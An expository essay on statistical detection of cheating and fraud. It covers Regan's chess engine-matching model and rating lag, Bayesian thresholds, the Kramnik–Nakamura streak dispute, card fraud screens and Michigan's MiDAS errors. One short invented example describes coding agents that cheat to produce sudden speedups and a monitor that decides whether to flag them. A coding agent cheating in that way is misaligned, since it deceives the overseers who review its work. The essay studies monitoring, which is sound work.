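Difficulty can matter more than rating in predicting how often an honest player will match a chess program's moves. Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal shared first place at Montreal in 1979, when Karpov was rated 2705 and Tal 2615. According to *Statistics and Analytics in Chess*, Tal matched the program on 61.6% of his moves, the highest rate in the tournament, and Karpov on 49.9%, the lowest. The model predicted 56.8% for Tal and 51.0% for Karpov, because Tal's games contained more positions with a clear best move. A rule that punished a fixed matching rate would have treated them very differently, although both were fairly close to their predicted rates.

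Even the full model misses some of what makes a position easy. Regan examined players rated 2000 to 2200 at a 2024 world championship for senior teams. They played at a level of about 3235, far above any human's rating, on moves that took them 10 seconds or less, but at about 1235 on moves that took 10 to 15 minutes. Players move quickly when the answer is plain to them and think for a long time when they are in trouble. The program's values evidently miss part of this, and Regan lists a better measure of difficulty among his next tasks. Without one, an accuser could make an ordinary player look superhuman by picking out his quick moves.

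The baseline also depends on which program the monitor uses. Javokhir Sindarov won a key game at the 2026 Candidates tournament, which selects a challenger for the world title, and people noticed that all his moves matched Stockfish 18's choices. Regan reproduced the result with Stockfish and with a newer program called Reckless, but he had not fully calibrated either one. Without full calibration, nobody can say how many of those moves an honest elite player would be expected to match.

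### Ratings that stood still while players improved

Official ratings froze in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic stopped most in-person tournaments, but young players went on studying and playing online.

Regan first noticed the problem in September 2020 while monitoring an online European youth championship with 689 players. To measure how well a group played, he uses his model to find the rating that best explains the quality of its moves, which he calls an intrinsic performance rating. *Pandemic Lag* reports that the ratings for the under-12 boys' and girls' sections were 83 and 235 points above his projections, and the rating for the main under-14 section was 125 above. The older sections were close to his projections.

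Cheating could also have raised these averages, and it is far more common online than in person. Regan saw four clear cases and thought that at least four of another five players were probably cheating. But removing the highest scores did not remove the discrepancy. Even if 2% of the players cheated and each played 1,000 points above their own level, the average would rise by only 20 points. A worldwide championship that November and December showed the same pattern on every continent.

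His correction adds points to a young player's official rating:

points added = 15 × months since April 2020 × (3000 − rating)/1000 × √(K/40)

The factor containing the rating applies only above 2000, where further improvement is harder. K sets how far one result can move an official rating. New and young players usually have a K of 40. Established players have a lower K, so the last factor gives them a smaller correction. For children born in 2008 or later, Regan replaced the 15 with 25.

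When Annie Wang won her title in July 2021, fifteen months had passed and her K was 20. The correction to her official rating of 2384 was therefore 15 × 15 × 0.616 × 0.707, or about 98 points, which gives Regan's estimate of 2482.

Regan called the formula a rough estimate and said his aim was "to be not very wrong". The 15 and 25 came from measurements at youth events. He thought they could be off by one or two, but that 10, 20 or 30 would usually fit worse.

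### Checking the correction

Regan used the US championships that month as a test, comparing the players' official and corrected ratings with the measured quality of their moves. The three events, all in St. Louis, had ten players each.

| Event | Average official rating | Average after correction | Measured level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior women | 2101 | 2300 | 2337 |
| Junior men (open to all) | 2492 | 2550 | 2527 |
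| Seniors | 2494 | 2494 | 2459 |

Each measured level is uncertain by about 80 points either way. The junior women played 236 points above their official average, well outside that range, but only 37 above the corrected one. This is good evidence that their official ratings were much too low. The other two events provide little evidence about the correction, because the junior men's result fits both their official and their corrected ratings, and the seniors received no correction.

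*Should These Quantities Be Linear?* reports similar results from two larger open tournaments held later, in July 2023. At Astana, the average corrected rating was 2341 and the measured level was 2347. At Biel, the figures were 2408 and 2383. The corrections averaged 229 and 242 points, so the remaining errors were much smaller than the original ones.

But a correction that is accurate on average can still be wrong for every player, as it would be if half the players were 150 points stronger than their corrected ratings and half were 150 points weaker. Regan recognizes this and uses the formula to show that his baseline is fair to the field as a whole, but makes a more specific estimate when he investigates a particular player.

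Velpula Sarayu's case shows how uncertain such an estimate can be. Regan's figure of 2398 came from a formula that ignores gender. He had noticed that teenage girls often fell short of the formula's estimates, and an alternative version gave her 2224, which is 174 points lower. He preferred the higher figure, partly because a girl who travels from India to Europe for an open tournament is likely to be unusually keen. Her later official ratings support his choice, but anyone monitoring that tournament would have had to choose without them.

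FIDE took such individual differences into account in 1986, when it added 100 points to the rating of every active female player except Susan Polgar. Women had mostly played each other, and their ratings had drifted downward as a group. Polgar had played many more men, so her rating was already comparable with men's ratings, and the bonus would have made it inaccurate.

### Lag outside the pandemic

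Rating lag existed before the pandemic, which made it much worse. *Elo Ratings* (Viswanath, 2016) compared the results of more than 570,000 games between juniors and adults with the predictions of the rating formula. On average, players under 18 were about 48 points stronger than their ratings implied. The gap rose to 85 points against opponents more than 20 years older, and to 105 against those more than 30 years older. Some of that increase may come from older players who are past their best and therefore overrated.

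Lag also spreads from one player's rating to another's. When an established player rated 2400 meets someone rated 1845 who plays at 2400 strength, the rating formula sets the established player's expected score far too high. With a K of 10, the established player loses nearly 5 points on average for each such game. Regan estimates that a dozen games against underrated children can lower a rating by 50 points or more. The established player is then underrated too, so a monitor may become too suspicious of an older player who has not improved.

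Official corrections to ratings create another problem. The statistician Jeff Sonas proposed compressing ratings between 1000 and 2000 into the range from 1400 to 2000, and FIDE made a one-time correction in March 2024. Under Sonas's rule, a player's rating would rise from 1500 to 1700 without the player getting any better. A model trained on the old scale would then overestimate that player's ability, making cheating harder to detect. Regan is retraining his model on games from 2025 onward to fit the new scale.

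### What a stale baseline does to extreme scores

A rating error that looks small on average can matter a great deal at the extremes. By Regan's figures, expected agreement with the program rises by about 1.6 percentage points for every 100 rating points, so a player who is underrated by 200 points should beat the baseline by about 3 percentage points. Over 270 moves, or roughly nine games, the standard deviation is also about 3 percentage points, so the rating lag raises the player's average z-score by about 1.

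The next table shows what happens to honest players when their average shifts by 1. It is an illustration, because it treats moves as independent and positions as equally difficult, and Regan's full test does neither.

| Score | Honest player with an accurate rating | Honest player 200 points underrated | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 6 | 7 times |
| Above 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 44 | 17 times |
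| Above 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 740 | about 40 times |
| Above 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 32,000 | about 110 times |

The underrated player's chance of exceeding each score equals the accurately rated player's chance of exceeding the score one row up in the table. Because the tail of the bell curve shrinks by a larger factor with each step, the same underrating multiplies false alarms by more at stricter thresholds. A stricter threshold still produces fewer false alarms overall, but a larger share of them will fall on underrated players.

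If a corrected rating is still even 50 points too low, a score above 4 is about three times as likely as it should be. If the estimates are right on average but typically miss by 100 points in either direction, some honest players will have baselines well below their strength, and scores above 4 will be about six times as common across the whole group as they should be.

A monitor can allow for this by treating the rating as a range and adding its uncertainty to the standard deviation. In the last example, the standard deviation would grow by about 13%, and a nominal score of 4 would fall to about 3.6. Some rating systems, such as Glicko, publish an uncertainty for each player. Regan says that the slack in his tests has been larger than this uncertainty for players with many recorded games. The allowance makes cheating somewhat harder to detect, but it accounts for the monitor's uncertainty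 about the player's ability.

### When a correction is too generous

Raising a player's baseline also makes cheating harder to detect. Suppose a cheat's play would average a z-score of 4 against an accurate baseline. With a threshold of 4, the monitor would flag about half of such performances. If the correction adds 200 points that the player has not earned, the average score drops to 3 and the monitor flags only about 16%. The formula would have given a young player who stopped studying during the pandemic the same correction as one who studied every day.

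Regan revised the formula in October 2022 to limit this risk. Under the earlier version, a player rated 1900 who was due 600 points would have reached 2500. The new version gives full credit only up to 2000 and then tapers off, so the same player reaches 2375.

He answers the charge that the estimates are still too generous mainly with evidence from whole tournaments. If the formula routinely raised young players' ratings too much, their measured play would fall short of their corrected ratings, and at events such as Astana it did not. This is a fair reply about the average player, but it does not show how large a correction a particular suspect deserves. For that he relies on the more specific estimates.

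He also argues that the most obvious cheats remain easy to detect. A 1700-rated player who borrows moves from a 3000-rated program stands out far more than a grandmaster who does the same. Under his settings, top programs agree with each other on 75% to 80% of moves, while a 1700-rated player should match on about 44%. Over 270 moves, that difference gives a z-score of about 10. An unearned correction of 200 points would reduce it to about 9, which makes no practical difference. The correction mainly benefits cheats who use the program only a little.

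Better information about the individual would reduce both kinds of error. Regan said that with the records of Sarayu's earlier games in India, he could measure her strength directly from her moves, without relying on her opponents' outdated ratings. Such records would distinguish a player who had improved steadily from one who suddenly played far better at a single event. But if a player was already cheating in the earlier games, the monitor would treat that level of play as normal, so the best games to use are those played under close supervision.

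## Setting the threshold: how common misconduct is, what errors cost and how many were checked

Even with an accurate baseline, somebody has to decide how strong the evidence must be before the monitor raises a flag. A sensible cutoff for the likelihood ratio depends on how common misconduct is and how much harm each kind of error does. The Neyman-Pearson lemma doesn't settle this choice, because it takes the permitted share of false alarms as given.

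### The cost rule

Suppose a monitor has evidence x about a subject and must either flag the subject or not. A flag does harm only if the subject is honest, so its expected cost is the probability of honesty given x, times the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent does harm only if the subject is dishonest, so its expected cost is the probability of misconduct given x, times the cost of a miss. The monitor should flag when silence has the higher expected cost, which means when

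P(misconduct given x) / P(honesty given x) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

The left side is the odds after the evidence. By Bayes' rule, it equals the odds before the evidence times the likelihood ratio. Dividing both sides by the odds before the evidence gives the threshold:

flag when likelihood ratio > (honest share / misconduct share) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If the base rate of misconduct is 1 subject in 100, honest subjects outnumber dishonest ones 99 to 1, and the ratio rises as misconduct becomes rarer. The harm an error does depends on what happens after a flag, so one monitor may need several thresholds.

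In the invented example of coding agents from the discussion of likelihood ratios, a sudden large speedup was 30 times as probable under cheating as under honesty. If 1% of the work involves cheating, honest work outnumbers it 99 to 1. When a flag only sends the code to a reviewer, a false alarm might be a fiftieth as bad as a miss. The threshold is then 99 × 1/50, or about 2, so the monitor should flag every sudden large speedup. When a flag automatically discards the work and shuts down the agent, a false alarm might be ten times as bad as a miss. The threshold is then 99 × 10, or 990, and a speedup alone is far too weak to justify a flag.

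How much harm each kind of error does is a matter of judgment, and people will disagree about it. But any threshold implies some ratio between those harms, even if no one has written it down.

### What a z-score of 4 is worth in chess

An honest chess player reaches a z-score of 4 about once in 31,574 performances. To estimate the odds that a player with such a score cheated, *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* divides 31,574 by the number of players for each cheater. The odds are about 3 to 1 if 1 in 10,000 players cheats in person, and about 300 to 1 if 1 in 100 cheats online.

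Odds of 3 to 1 would mean that one in four convicted players was innocent. Regan's target comes from the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which requires "comfortable satisfaction" that an athlete broke the rules. He takes this to mean confidence between 99% and 99.9% and favors 99.5%, or one wrong verdict in 200. Under the cost rule, 99.5% is the right standard if convicting an honest player is 199 times as bad as letting a cheater go. The likelihood ratio needed to convict someone of cheating in person would then have to exceed 9,999 × 199, or about 2 million.

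The odds of 3 to 1 and 300 to 1 hold only if cheats almost always score 4 or more. If only one cheat in ten does, the odds fall to about 1 to 3 in person and 30 to 1 online, because 1 honest performance in 31,574 still reaches 4 if the z-scores are accurate. Regan argues instead that the odds stay the same, because a test that misses most cheats will also miss most of the honest players who happen to play brilliantly. That would be true if the test lowered everyone's scores, but then the z-scores would not be accurate.

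There is a further problem for a player who only just reaches the threshold. The figure of 1 in 31,574 covers every score from 4 upward, including scores of 6 and 7, which are far stronger evidence than a 4. For a single player, the monitor should ask how probable that player's own score is under each explanation. Suppose cheats' scores follow a bell curve as wide as the honest one, but centered on a higher average m. The likelihood ratio for a score of z is then

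exp(m × z − m²/2)

This is largest when m equals z, so it cannot exceed exp(z²/2). The next table uses that limit and the same base rates of 1 in 10,000 in person and 1 in 100 online.

| z-score | Honest performances that reach it | Largest likelihood ratio at exactly that score | Odds of cheating, in person | Odds of cheating, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 1 in 31,574 | 3,000 | 1 to 3 | 30 to 1 |
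| 4.25 | 1 in 94,000 | 8,400 | about even | 84 to 1 |
| 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million | 270,000 | 27 to 1 | 2,700 to 1 |

So a player who scores exactly 4 in person is more likely to be honest than not, even on assumptions that favor the monitor. Reaching 99.5% confidence from the moves alone that a player cheated would require a score of at least 5.4 in person or 4.4 online. The slack Regan builds into his scores may make up some of the difference.

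### FIDE's thresholds

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), which took effect on November 18, 2024, set a threshold of 4.25 for online chess and 5.00 for in-person chess, or 2.50 in support of other evidence. The same figures appear in the final draft of FIDE's *Anti-Cheating Regulations* (2022). FIDE (2025) has since approved an update to its fair-play definitions, so the thresholds may have changed.

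According to the regulations, the odds that a player with an online score of 4.25 cheated are about 1,000 to 1. That figure is much too high for a player who barely reaches 4.25, because it is based on the whole tail of the bell curve above that score and on the assumption that nearly all cheats score that high.

Crossing the threshold creates a presumption of cheating, and if FIDE starts disciplinary proceedings, the player must prove innocence. FIDE treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it rests only on the unsupported assumption that someone is too strong for their rating. But a badly underrated player could still cross the threshold, and would then have to show that the baseline was wrong.

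The much lower figure of 2.50 makes sense only if the other evidence is strong. Honest players reach 2.50 about once in 161 performances. Even if every cheat reached it, the score would contribute only a factor of 161 toward the 2 million required for a conviction for cheating in person. The other evidence would have to contribute a factor of more than 12,000. A phone hidden on the player's body might do that. A phone switched off in a bag is weaker evidence, because many honest players may bring one. If 1,000 players a year do, as Regan supposes, one of them would score 4 or more by chance about once in 32 years.

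### How many players, and how many places to look

The look-elsewhere effect is a separate source of error. According to *Who is allowed to cheat?* (2013), the term arose in the search for the Higgs particle, when physicists looked for bumps in their data that might reveal a new particle.

If an honest case has a probability p of reaching some score, the chance that at least one of n independent honest cases reaches it is

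1 − (1 − p)^n

Regan estimates that FIDE's prize-giving events produce nearly 100,000 player results a year. Even if nobody cheated, about three of those results would have z-scores of 4 or more, and the chance of seeing at least one is 96%. A score of 5 would turn up about once in 35 years. Anyone who judges the year's most extreme score as if it were the only result checked will badly overestimate the evidence of cheating.

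A monitor that already uses a base rate for each player should not also divide the odds by the number of players, because that would count the same thing twice. If the cheating rate is 1 in 10,000, then 100,000 results include, on average, 10 by cheats and about 3 high scores by honest players, and 10,000 results include 1 and 0.3. The ratio is the same, so the odds that a player with a high score cheated don't depend on how many results were checked.

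An analyst who chooses what to count after seeing the data does need to correct for the number of places searched. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* gives the example of a player who wears a heavy sweater in hot June weather and has a z-score of 3.29, which an honest player reaches about once in 2,000 performances. If ten players a year dress like that, the combination will arise by chance about once in 200 years. But if any of ten such oddities would have made officials equally suspicious, they will wrongly suspect someone about once in 20 years.

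One person's long record also contains many stretches that could look suspicious by chance. In *Have I Been Cheating at Wordle?*, Regan (2023) describes his own results at Wordle, a daily puzzle in which players get six tries to guess a word. Over five days in December 2023, he solved three puzzles in two tries and two in three tries. Multiplying the usual frequencies of such results gives odds of about 67,500 to 1 against, but the results could have come in any of ten orders, which reduces the odds to 6,750 to 1. He would also have noticed other clusters. The chance of at least three two-try solutions in a given five days is about 1 in 590, and his record of 484 games contains 480 overlapping runs of five, so one such cluster is hardly surprising. Over the whole record, he solved 5.8% of the puzzles in two tries, almost exactly the average for all players.

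For winning streaks, there is an exact formula. Diao (2025), in *Fast Algorithm for Calculating Probability of Chess Winning Streaks*, worked it out for games with varying chances of winning. If the chance of winning each game is always w, and P(n) is the probability that the first n games contain no streak of k wins, the formula simplifies to

P(n + 1) = P(n) − (1 − w) × w^k × P(n − k)

The subtracted term is the chance that game n + 1 completes the first such streak. This requires the player to win the last k games, fail to win the one before them, and have no earlier streak. Diao considered 30,000 games in which the chance of winning varied evenly between 85% and 100%. A streak of at least 75 wins was almost certain, and one of at least 100 had about a 60% chance.

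### Kramnik's suspicion of Hikaru Nakamura

Hikaru Nakamura, a five-time US champion, is one of the world's best players at fast chess. In November 2023 he scored 45.5 points in 46 three-minute games on Chess.com, winning 45 and drawing one. Vladimir Kramnik, who had faced a statistical accusation himself in 2006, found this suspicious. In a blog post that Diao quotes, he wrote that some performances by Nakamura and his opponents had probabilities "way below one percent", according to mathematicians. (FIDE's ethics commission sanctioned Kramnik in July 2026 over public statements about other players, according to ChessBase's *FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission issues a decision* (2026).)

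Concluding that someone is guilty only because the evidence would be unlikely if they were innocent is called the prosecutor's fallacy. Reading a z-score as the chance that a player is honest is the same mistake. Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, compare Kramnik's reasoning to the case of Sally Clark, a British solicitor wrongly convicted of murdering her two children. The prosecution put the chance of two natural deaths at 1 in 73 million, a figure that wrongly treated the deaths as independent. Even a correct figure would not have been the probability that she was innocent. Double murders are also extremely rare, so the jury needed to compare how likely the two explanations were.

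Kramnik's argument also depended on the probability of winning each game. A player who wins 90% of the time has about a 1 in 600 chance of winning 61 particular games in a row. At 80%, the chance is about 1 in 800,000. A small error in this probability can therefore make an unusual streak look impossible.

### Simulating Nakamura's whole record

Chess.com's chief executive asked Jeffrey Rosenthal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, to examine the streaks. Rosenthal (2025), in *An Investigation Into Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess*, reports that he took no payment and was free to analyze the data as he wished. The site gave him the results of 293,047 games by seven leading players, including 57,421 that Nakamura played between January 2014 and July 2024. Nakamura scored 83.4% of the possible points in those games.

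Rosenthal used all seven players' games to estimate how results depend on ratings. If d is White's rating minus Black's, his formulas are

White's expected score: S = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(d + 18)/381))

probability of a draw: D = 0.120 × exp(−((d + 19)/417)²)

probability that White wins: W = S − D/2

The 18 allows for the small advantage of moving first. With White and a lead of 250 rating points, a player would win about 80% of games and draw about 8%. Rosenthal also checked whether Nakamura had hot and cold spells. After adjusting for the ratings, he found almost no correlation between one game and the next, so he treated the games as independent. In any case, hot spells would have made long streaks more likely.

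He defined a streak as a run of games with no losses and at most one draw, to fit the run that Kramnik had questioned. Some of Nakamura's longest streaks were unremarkable because his opponents were so weak. In one streak of 121 games, Nakamura's average rating was 3016 and his opponents' was 1579, and under the model he had a 12.8% chance of doing that well. The 46-game streak was rarer, with a probability of 1 in 521 when considered alone.

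But 57,421 games contain 1,248 separate blocks of 46. If each block had a 1 in 521 chance of producing such a streak, the chance of at least one would be about 91%. This figure is rough because some blocks had much stronger opponents than others and streaks can straddle two blocks.

To avoid such approximations, Rosenthal simulated the entire record 10,000 times, keeping the actual ratings and colors and drawing new results from his formulas. Nakamura's rarest streak, 41 games in March 2020, had a probability of 1 in 6,943 on its own. In 45% of the simulations, the rarest streak was at least as improbable. Rosenthal then made the same comparison for the second- through 21st-rarest streaks, including the 46-game streak, which ranked 11th. The most unusual finding was that Nakamura had four streaks with probabilities of 1 in 2,437 or less, which happened in 12.3% of simulations.

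### Kramnik's objections

Kramnik responded to Rosenthal's first report with a long video and later another. Some of his objections were easy to answer. He complained that the formula for expected scores was fitted only to White's results, but Black's score is always one minus White's, so fitting Black's results would give the same curve. He also objected to combining ten years of games, since players' strength changes. In *Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess*, Rosenthal (2024) replied that he had used each player's rating at the time of each game.

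Kramnik also argued that games with one minute per player should not be mixed with three-minute games, and that Nakamura's own games should not help set the baseline for judging him. The second point is valid in principle, because a cheat's results could make cheating look normal. Rosenthal repeated the analysis with both changes.

| Games and model | Rarest streak | Simulations with a streak at least that rare | Probability of the 46-game streak |
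|---|---|---|---|
| All 57,421 games | 1 in 6,943 | 45% | 1 in 521 |
| The 35,449 three-minute games | 1 in 3,380 | 46% | 1 in 231 |
| The same games, with a model fitted without Nakamura's | 1 in 2,662 | 55% | 1 in 192 |

The changes made the streaks look less suspicious. In the three-minute games, most of Nakamura's less extreme streaks were more probable than the corresponding streaks in about nine out of ten simulations. The model may therefore slightly overestimate how often he should win at that speed, but the results show no sign of an excess of streaks.

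Kramnik also pointed to more recent streaks. On February 16 and 17, 2024, Nakamura played 230 games and won 59 in a row. His rating advantage averaged 524 points across those 59 games, and Rosenthal calculated the streak's probability as 1 in 158. Simulating only the three-minute games from 2024 again showed nothing unusual.

Finally, Kramnik asked why Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player, had so few long streaks. Nakamura had 21 streaks of at least 25 games with a probability below 1 in 200, while Carlsen had one. But Carlsen had played only 5,104 games on the site, and his average rating advantage was 242 points, compared with 400 for Nakamura.

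All these calculations take the ratings as given. Rosenthal points out that someone who cheated steadily in every game would get a very high rating, so the model would predict long streaks. Someone who cheated in every second game might have no long streaks. His analysis answers Kramnik's argument about streaks, but it is not a general test of honesty.

### A 99.6% chance of honesty

Maharaj and colleagues used Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that Nakamura was honest. They started with odds of 10,000 to 1 in favor of honesty, based on a remark about online cheating by the former world champion Viswanathan Anand. From an average rating gap of 366 points, they estimated that Nakamura would win 89% of his games. The probability of exactly 45 wins in 46 games was then 0.0286, or 1 in 35. They assumed, in Kramnik's favor, that a cheat would be certain to produce the streak. The odds of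 honesty after the streak were therefore 10,000 × 0.0286, or 286 to 1, which is a probability of about 99.6%.

The result depends heavily on the starting odds. With odds of 500 to 1, the probability of honesty falls to 93.5%. Anand's figure is also an uncertain guide, because Chicago Booth's *Did a US Chess Champion Cheat?* describes it as the share of online games that involve cheating, which could be much lower than the share of players who ever cheat. Regan's estimates for online players are at least 50 times higher, though they are not specific to famous grandmasters with a lot to lose.

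The probability of the streak is doubtful too. Maharaj and colleagues used the expected score as the probability of winning, although part of that score comes from draws. They also counted any 45 wins and one other result, whether a draw or a loss. Rosenthal corrected both problems and got 1 in 521. The next table shows how their answer changes with this figure if the rest of their calculation stays the same.

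| Odds of honesty before the streak | Probability of honesty if the streak is 1 in 35 | Probability of honesty if the streak is 1 in 521 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 1 | 99.6% | 95% |
| 500 to 1 | 93.5% | 49% |
| 100 to 1 | 74% | 16% |

If we applied the same method with Rosenthal's better estimate of the streak and a base rate within Regan's range for online chess, we would conclude that Nakamura probably cheated. That would be a mistake, because the calculation still leaves out the other 57,375 games.

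### Does it matter that Kramnik chose the streak?

Nakamura argued in his defense that Kramnik had cherry-picked 46 games from a much longer record. Rosenthal's analysis supports him, but Maharaj and colleagues reject the argument, saying it violates the likelihood principle. Under this principle, all the evidence in the data lies in how probable each hypothesis makes those data, so it doesn't matter why an experimenter stopped collecting them.

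*A Chess Scandal Revisited*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, accepts the principle but argues that it doesn't apply here. Suppose someone tosses a coin and gets nine heads followed by a tail. A Bayesian draws the same conclusion whether the plan was to toss ten times or to stop at the first tail. But the principle doesn't justify picking those ten tosses out of a much longer sequence and ignoring the rest. *A Chess Scandal Revisited* calls this using the data twice, because a streak chosen for looking suspicious will also look suspicious when tested.

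This argument is right. The likelihood principle lets a statistician ignore results that might have happened but didn't, and Nakamura's other games did happen. His objection is therefore sound even under the principle that Maharaj and colleagues cite against it.

Some statisticians reject the principle itself. *“Intentions (in your head)” is the code word for “error probabilities”* (2018) argues that accepting the principle rules out the direct way to correct for selection, which is to calculate how often the whole procedure, including the search, would mislead. Rosenthal's simulations do roughly that. But Bayesians can correct for selection in another way.

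Boonstra and Meester (2024), in *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes*, studied two bridge players accused of signaling to each other by placing cards horizontally or vertically. The accusers had worked out the supposed code from the players' own games, and someone with enough imagination can find a code to fit almost any sequence. Boonstra and Meester therefore divided the prior probability of cheating among all the codes that would have been useful. The alleged code matched 83 of 85 cards, which gave a likelihood ratio of about 4 × 10^19. Even if there were a million useful codes, the evidence would be overwhelming.

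After the same correction, cheating is an unlikely explanation for the 46-game streak. Suppose there was a 1 in 100 chance that Nakamura cheated during one block of 46 games somewhere in his record. Dividing that chance among 1,248 blocks gives about 1 in 125,000 for any particular block. A likelihood ratio of 521 raises this to only about 1 in 240.

Kramnik replied to the blog post that he had identified several streaks, not just one. *A Chess Scandal Revisited II* concedes that analyzing only one of them was odd, but says that choosing several streaks and leaving out the rest of the games has the same flaw. Rosenthal's comparison of the 21 rarest streaks is useful here because it allows for a suspicious number of streaks as well as a single extraordinary one.

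The second post also expresses doubt that Nakamura's results can provide much evidence of cheating, because he beats nearly everyone anyway. If he honestly wins 89% of his games, each win multiplies the odds that he is cheating by at most 1/0.89, or about 1.12, even if cheating would guarantee a win. Against opponents he would honestly beat only half the time, each win could double the odds. Results against weak opponents are therefore a poor way to monitor an exceptionally strong player.

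The moves themselves are more informative. Regan ran his usual tests on the 46 games and got z-scores between 0.6 and 1.7, all within the normal range. Nakamura had played 50 to 75 rating points better than expected, while his opponents had played more than 200 points worse. Regan then added the next six games against the last opponent, two of which Nakamura lost, because he considered this the minimum for a fair selection. The z-scores fell to between −0.20 and 0.5.

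## Counting the honest people a fraud screen stops

Rosenthal could simulate one chess player's whole record 10,000 times, but a bank has to judge millions of payments, each in a moment, so nobody can study every case with that care. Whether a fraud screen is fair depends on how often it is wrong overall, and two error rates are easy to confuse.

### The false-alarm rate and the share of wrong flags

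A screen's false-alarm rate is the share of honest cases it flags, and its share of wrong flags is the share of flagged cases that are honest. Suppose a screen catches 88% of fraudulent payments and flags 0.1% of honest ones. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026), fraud affects about 1 in 10,000 payment transactions, so ten million payments would include about 1,000 frauds. The table compares this setting with one where the same screen faces far more fraud.

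| Ten million payments | Fraud in 1 of 10,000 | Fraud in 1 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments flagged | 880 | 176,000 |
| Honest payments flagged | 9,999 | 9,800 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Share of wrong flags | 92% | 5% |

If f is the false-alarm rate, d the share of fraud that the screen catches and b the base rate, then

share of wrong flags = f(1 − b) / (f(1 − b) + d × b)

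An honest customer's risk of being stopped on each payment depends only on f. The share of wrong flags matters more to an investigator deciding whether to believe a flag, and it can change even if the screen treats honest people the same way. De Nederlandsche Bank's *More fraud in payments in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of fraudulent transactions in the Netherlands rose by 30% in a year, to about 658,000. A rise of that size would lower the share of wrong flags in the first column from 92% to 90%, but the screen would still stop the same number of honest payments.

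A small false-alarm rate also adds up over one person's payments. At a rate of 0.1%, a customer who makes 500 honest payments a year has a 39% chance of having at least one wrongly stopped, if the errors are independent.

### How a card payment gets its score

An early fraud screen might have checked only whether a payment was large or came from abroad. Later systems compare the payment with the card's history. Wedge, Kanter and colleagues built one from the records of the Spanish bank BBVA (*Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, 2017). For each payment, their software calculated 236 quantities. Some described the payment, such as its amount and the type of merchant, and others summarized the card's past, such as its average payment, the usual time between payments and the number of countries where the customer had used it. A set of 100 decision trees, each a branching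 series of simple questions, turned these quantities into a probability of fraud.

The researchers used 2.66 million payments to train the model and another 326,000 to choose a threshold that would catch at least 89% of fraud. They then tested the model on 1.85 million payments that were not in the training data. The rates below are calculated from their counts.

| System | Honest payments flagged | False-alarm rate | Share of wrong flags | Cost to the bank |
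|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing system | 289,124 | 16% | 88% | €445,000 |
| New model without card history | 162,302 | 9% | 81% | €915,000 |
| New model with card history | 53,592 | 3% | 59% | €678,000 |
| The same, with large payments given more weight | 133,254 | 7% | 78% | €255,000 |

The second and third rows give the clearest evidence for using history, because the screens in both rows use the same method and catch nearly the same number of frauds. Adding history removed two-thirds of the false alarms. The history did not have to be very fresh. When the software updated each card's history only every 35 days, the share of wrong flags rose from 59% to 64%.

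Yet the model with the fewest false alarms would have cost the bank more than its existing system. Both missed around 5,000 frauds, but those the new model missed averaged about €122, against €26 for the existing system. Wedge and colleagues therefore weighted each probability by the size of the payment, which more than doubled the model's false alarms and cut the total cost by over 60%. To estimate the cost of a false alarm, they assumed that half of the declined sales would not go through on the card, and that the bank would lose its 1.75% fee on those. That comes to about €1.10 for each of the existing system's false alarms, on payments averaging €126. This estimate omits the shop's lost sale and the customer's trouble, which makes more false alarms look acceptable under the cost rule for thresholds.

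The test also contained far more fraud than a bank normally sees, because every card in it had at least one fraudulent payment. About 1 payment in 43 was fraudulent, compared with roughly 1 in 7,350 in the full dataset. If 1 payment in 10,000 were fraudulent, the third system's error rates would produce about 340 false alarms for every fraud it caught. This projection is rough, because honest payments on cards that thieves have also used may be unusually hard to classify. Still, a bank would have to choose a much stricter threshold for everyday use.

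Wedge and colleagues cite an industry estimate that about 1 in 6 customers had a valid payment declined in a year. A false-alarm rate of only 0.036% per payment would create that risk for someone who makes 500 payments a year.

The honest people a card screen stops are those whose spending has changed, perhaps because they are traveling or furnishing a house. Skill has nothing to do with it. A history of foreign payments protects a customer who has always traveled, because such payments are normal for that card, but a customer on a first trip has no such history.

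### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud, as FOX 17 (2016) reported. It therefore did more than flag cases for somebody to check. A lawsuit filed in 2015 alleged that the software sent out questions and then determined on its own whether payments were improper, according to the Associated Press (2017).

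Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes state records that point to a major fault in importing data. The system often accused people without all the information needed to determine whether they had committed fraud, so a gap in the agency's own files could contribute to an accusation.

Between late 2013 and mid-2015, the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state reviewed some of those cases and found that 93% of the fraud findings in them were wrong.

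That 93% is the share of flags that were wrong. It can't tell us what fraction of honest claimants the system accused, because that depends on how many honest claims it processed. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives a minimum number of victims. If there had been a million honest claimants, a figure invented for illustration, 20,000 false accusations would be a false-alarm rate of 2%. An official could then have called the system 98% accurate on honest people, even though 93% of its flags were wrong. Reports of a screen's accuracy often don't specify which rate they give.

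Multiplying 93% by 53,633 also doesn't show that there were 50,000 false findings, because the state had reviewed only some of the cases and the Associated Press ties the 93% to determinations made by the computer. Cases in which staff took part may have had a different error rate.

The agency said employees would double-check the findings starting in the fall of 2015. It later hired Deloitte to build a replacement for MiDAS, which WCMU (2024) reported the state planned to introduce in two phases. The false accusations had nothing to do with claimants' competence. Errors in the state's data could lead to an accusation even when a claimant's circumstances were ordinary.

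### Doctors compared with the wrong peers

Skill matters more in medical billing than in other areas of fraud screening. Insurers look for doctors who bill for far more of a service than their peers. This can expose a doctor who bills for treatment that never took place, but it can also flag an honest one whose job is unusual.

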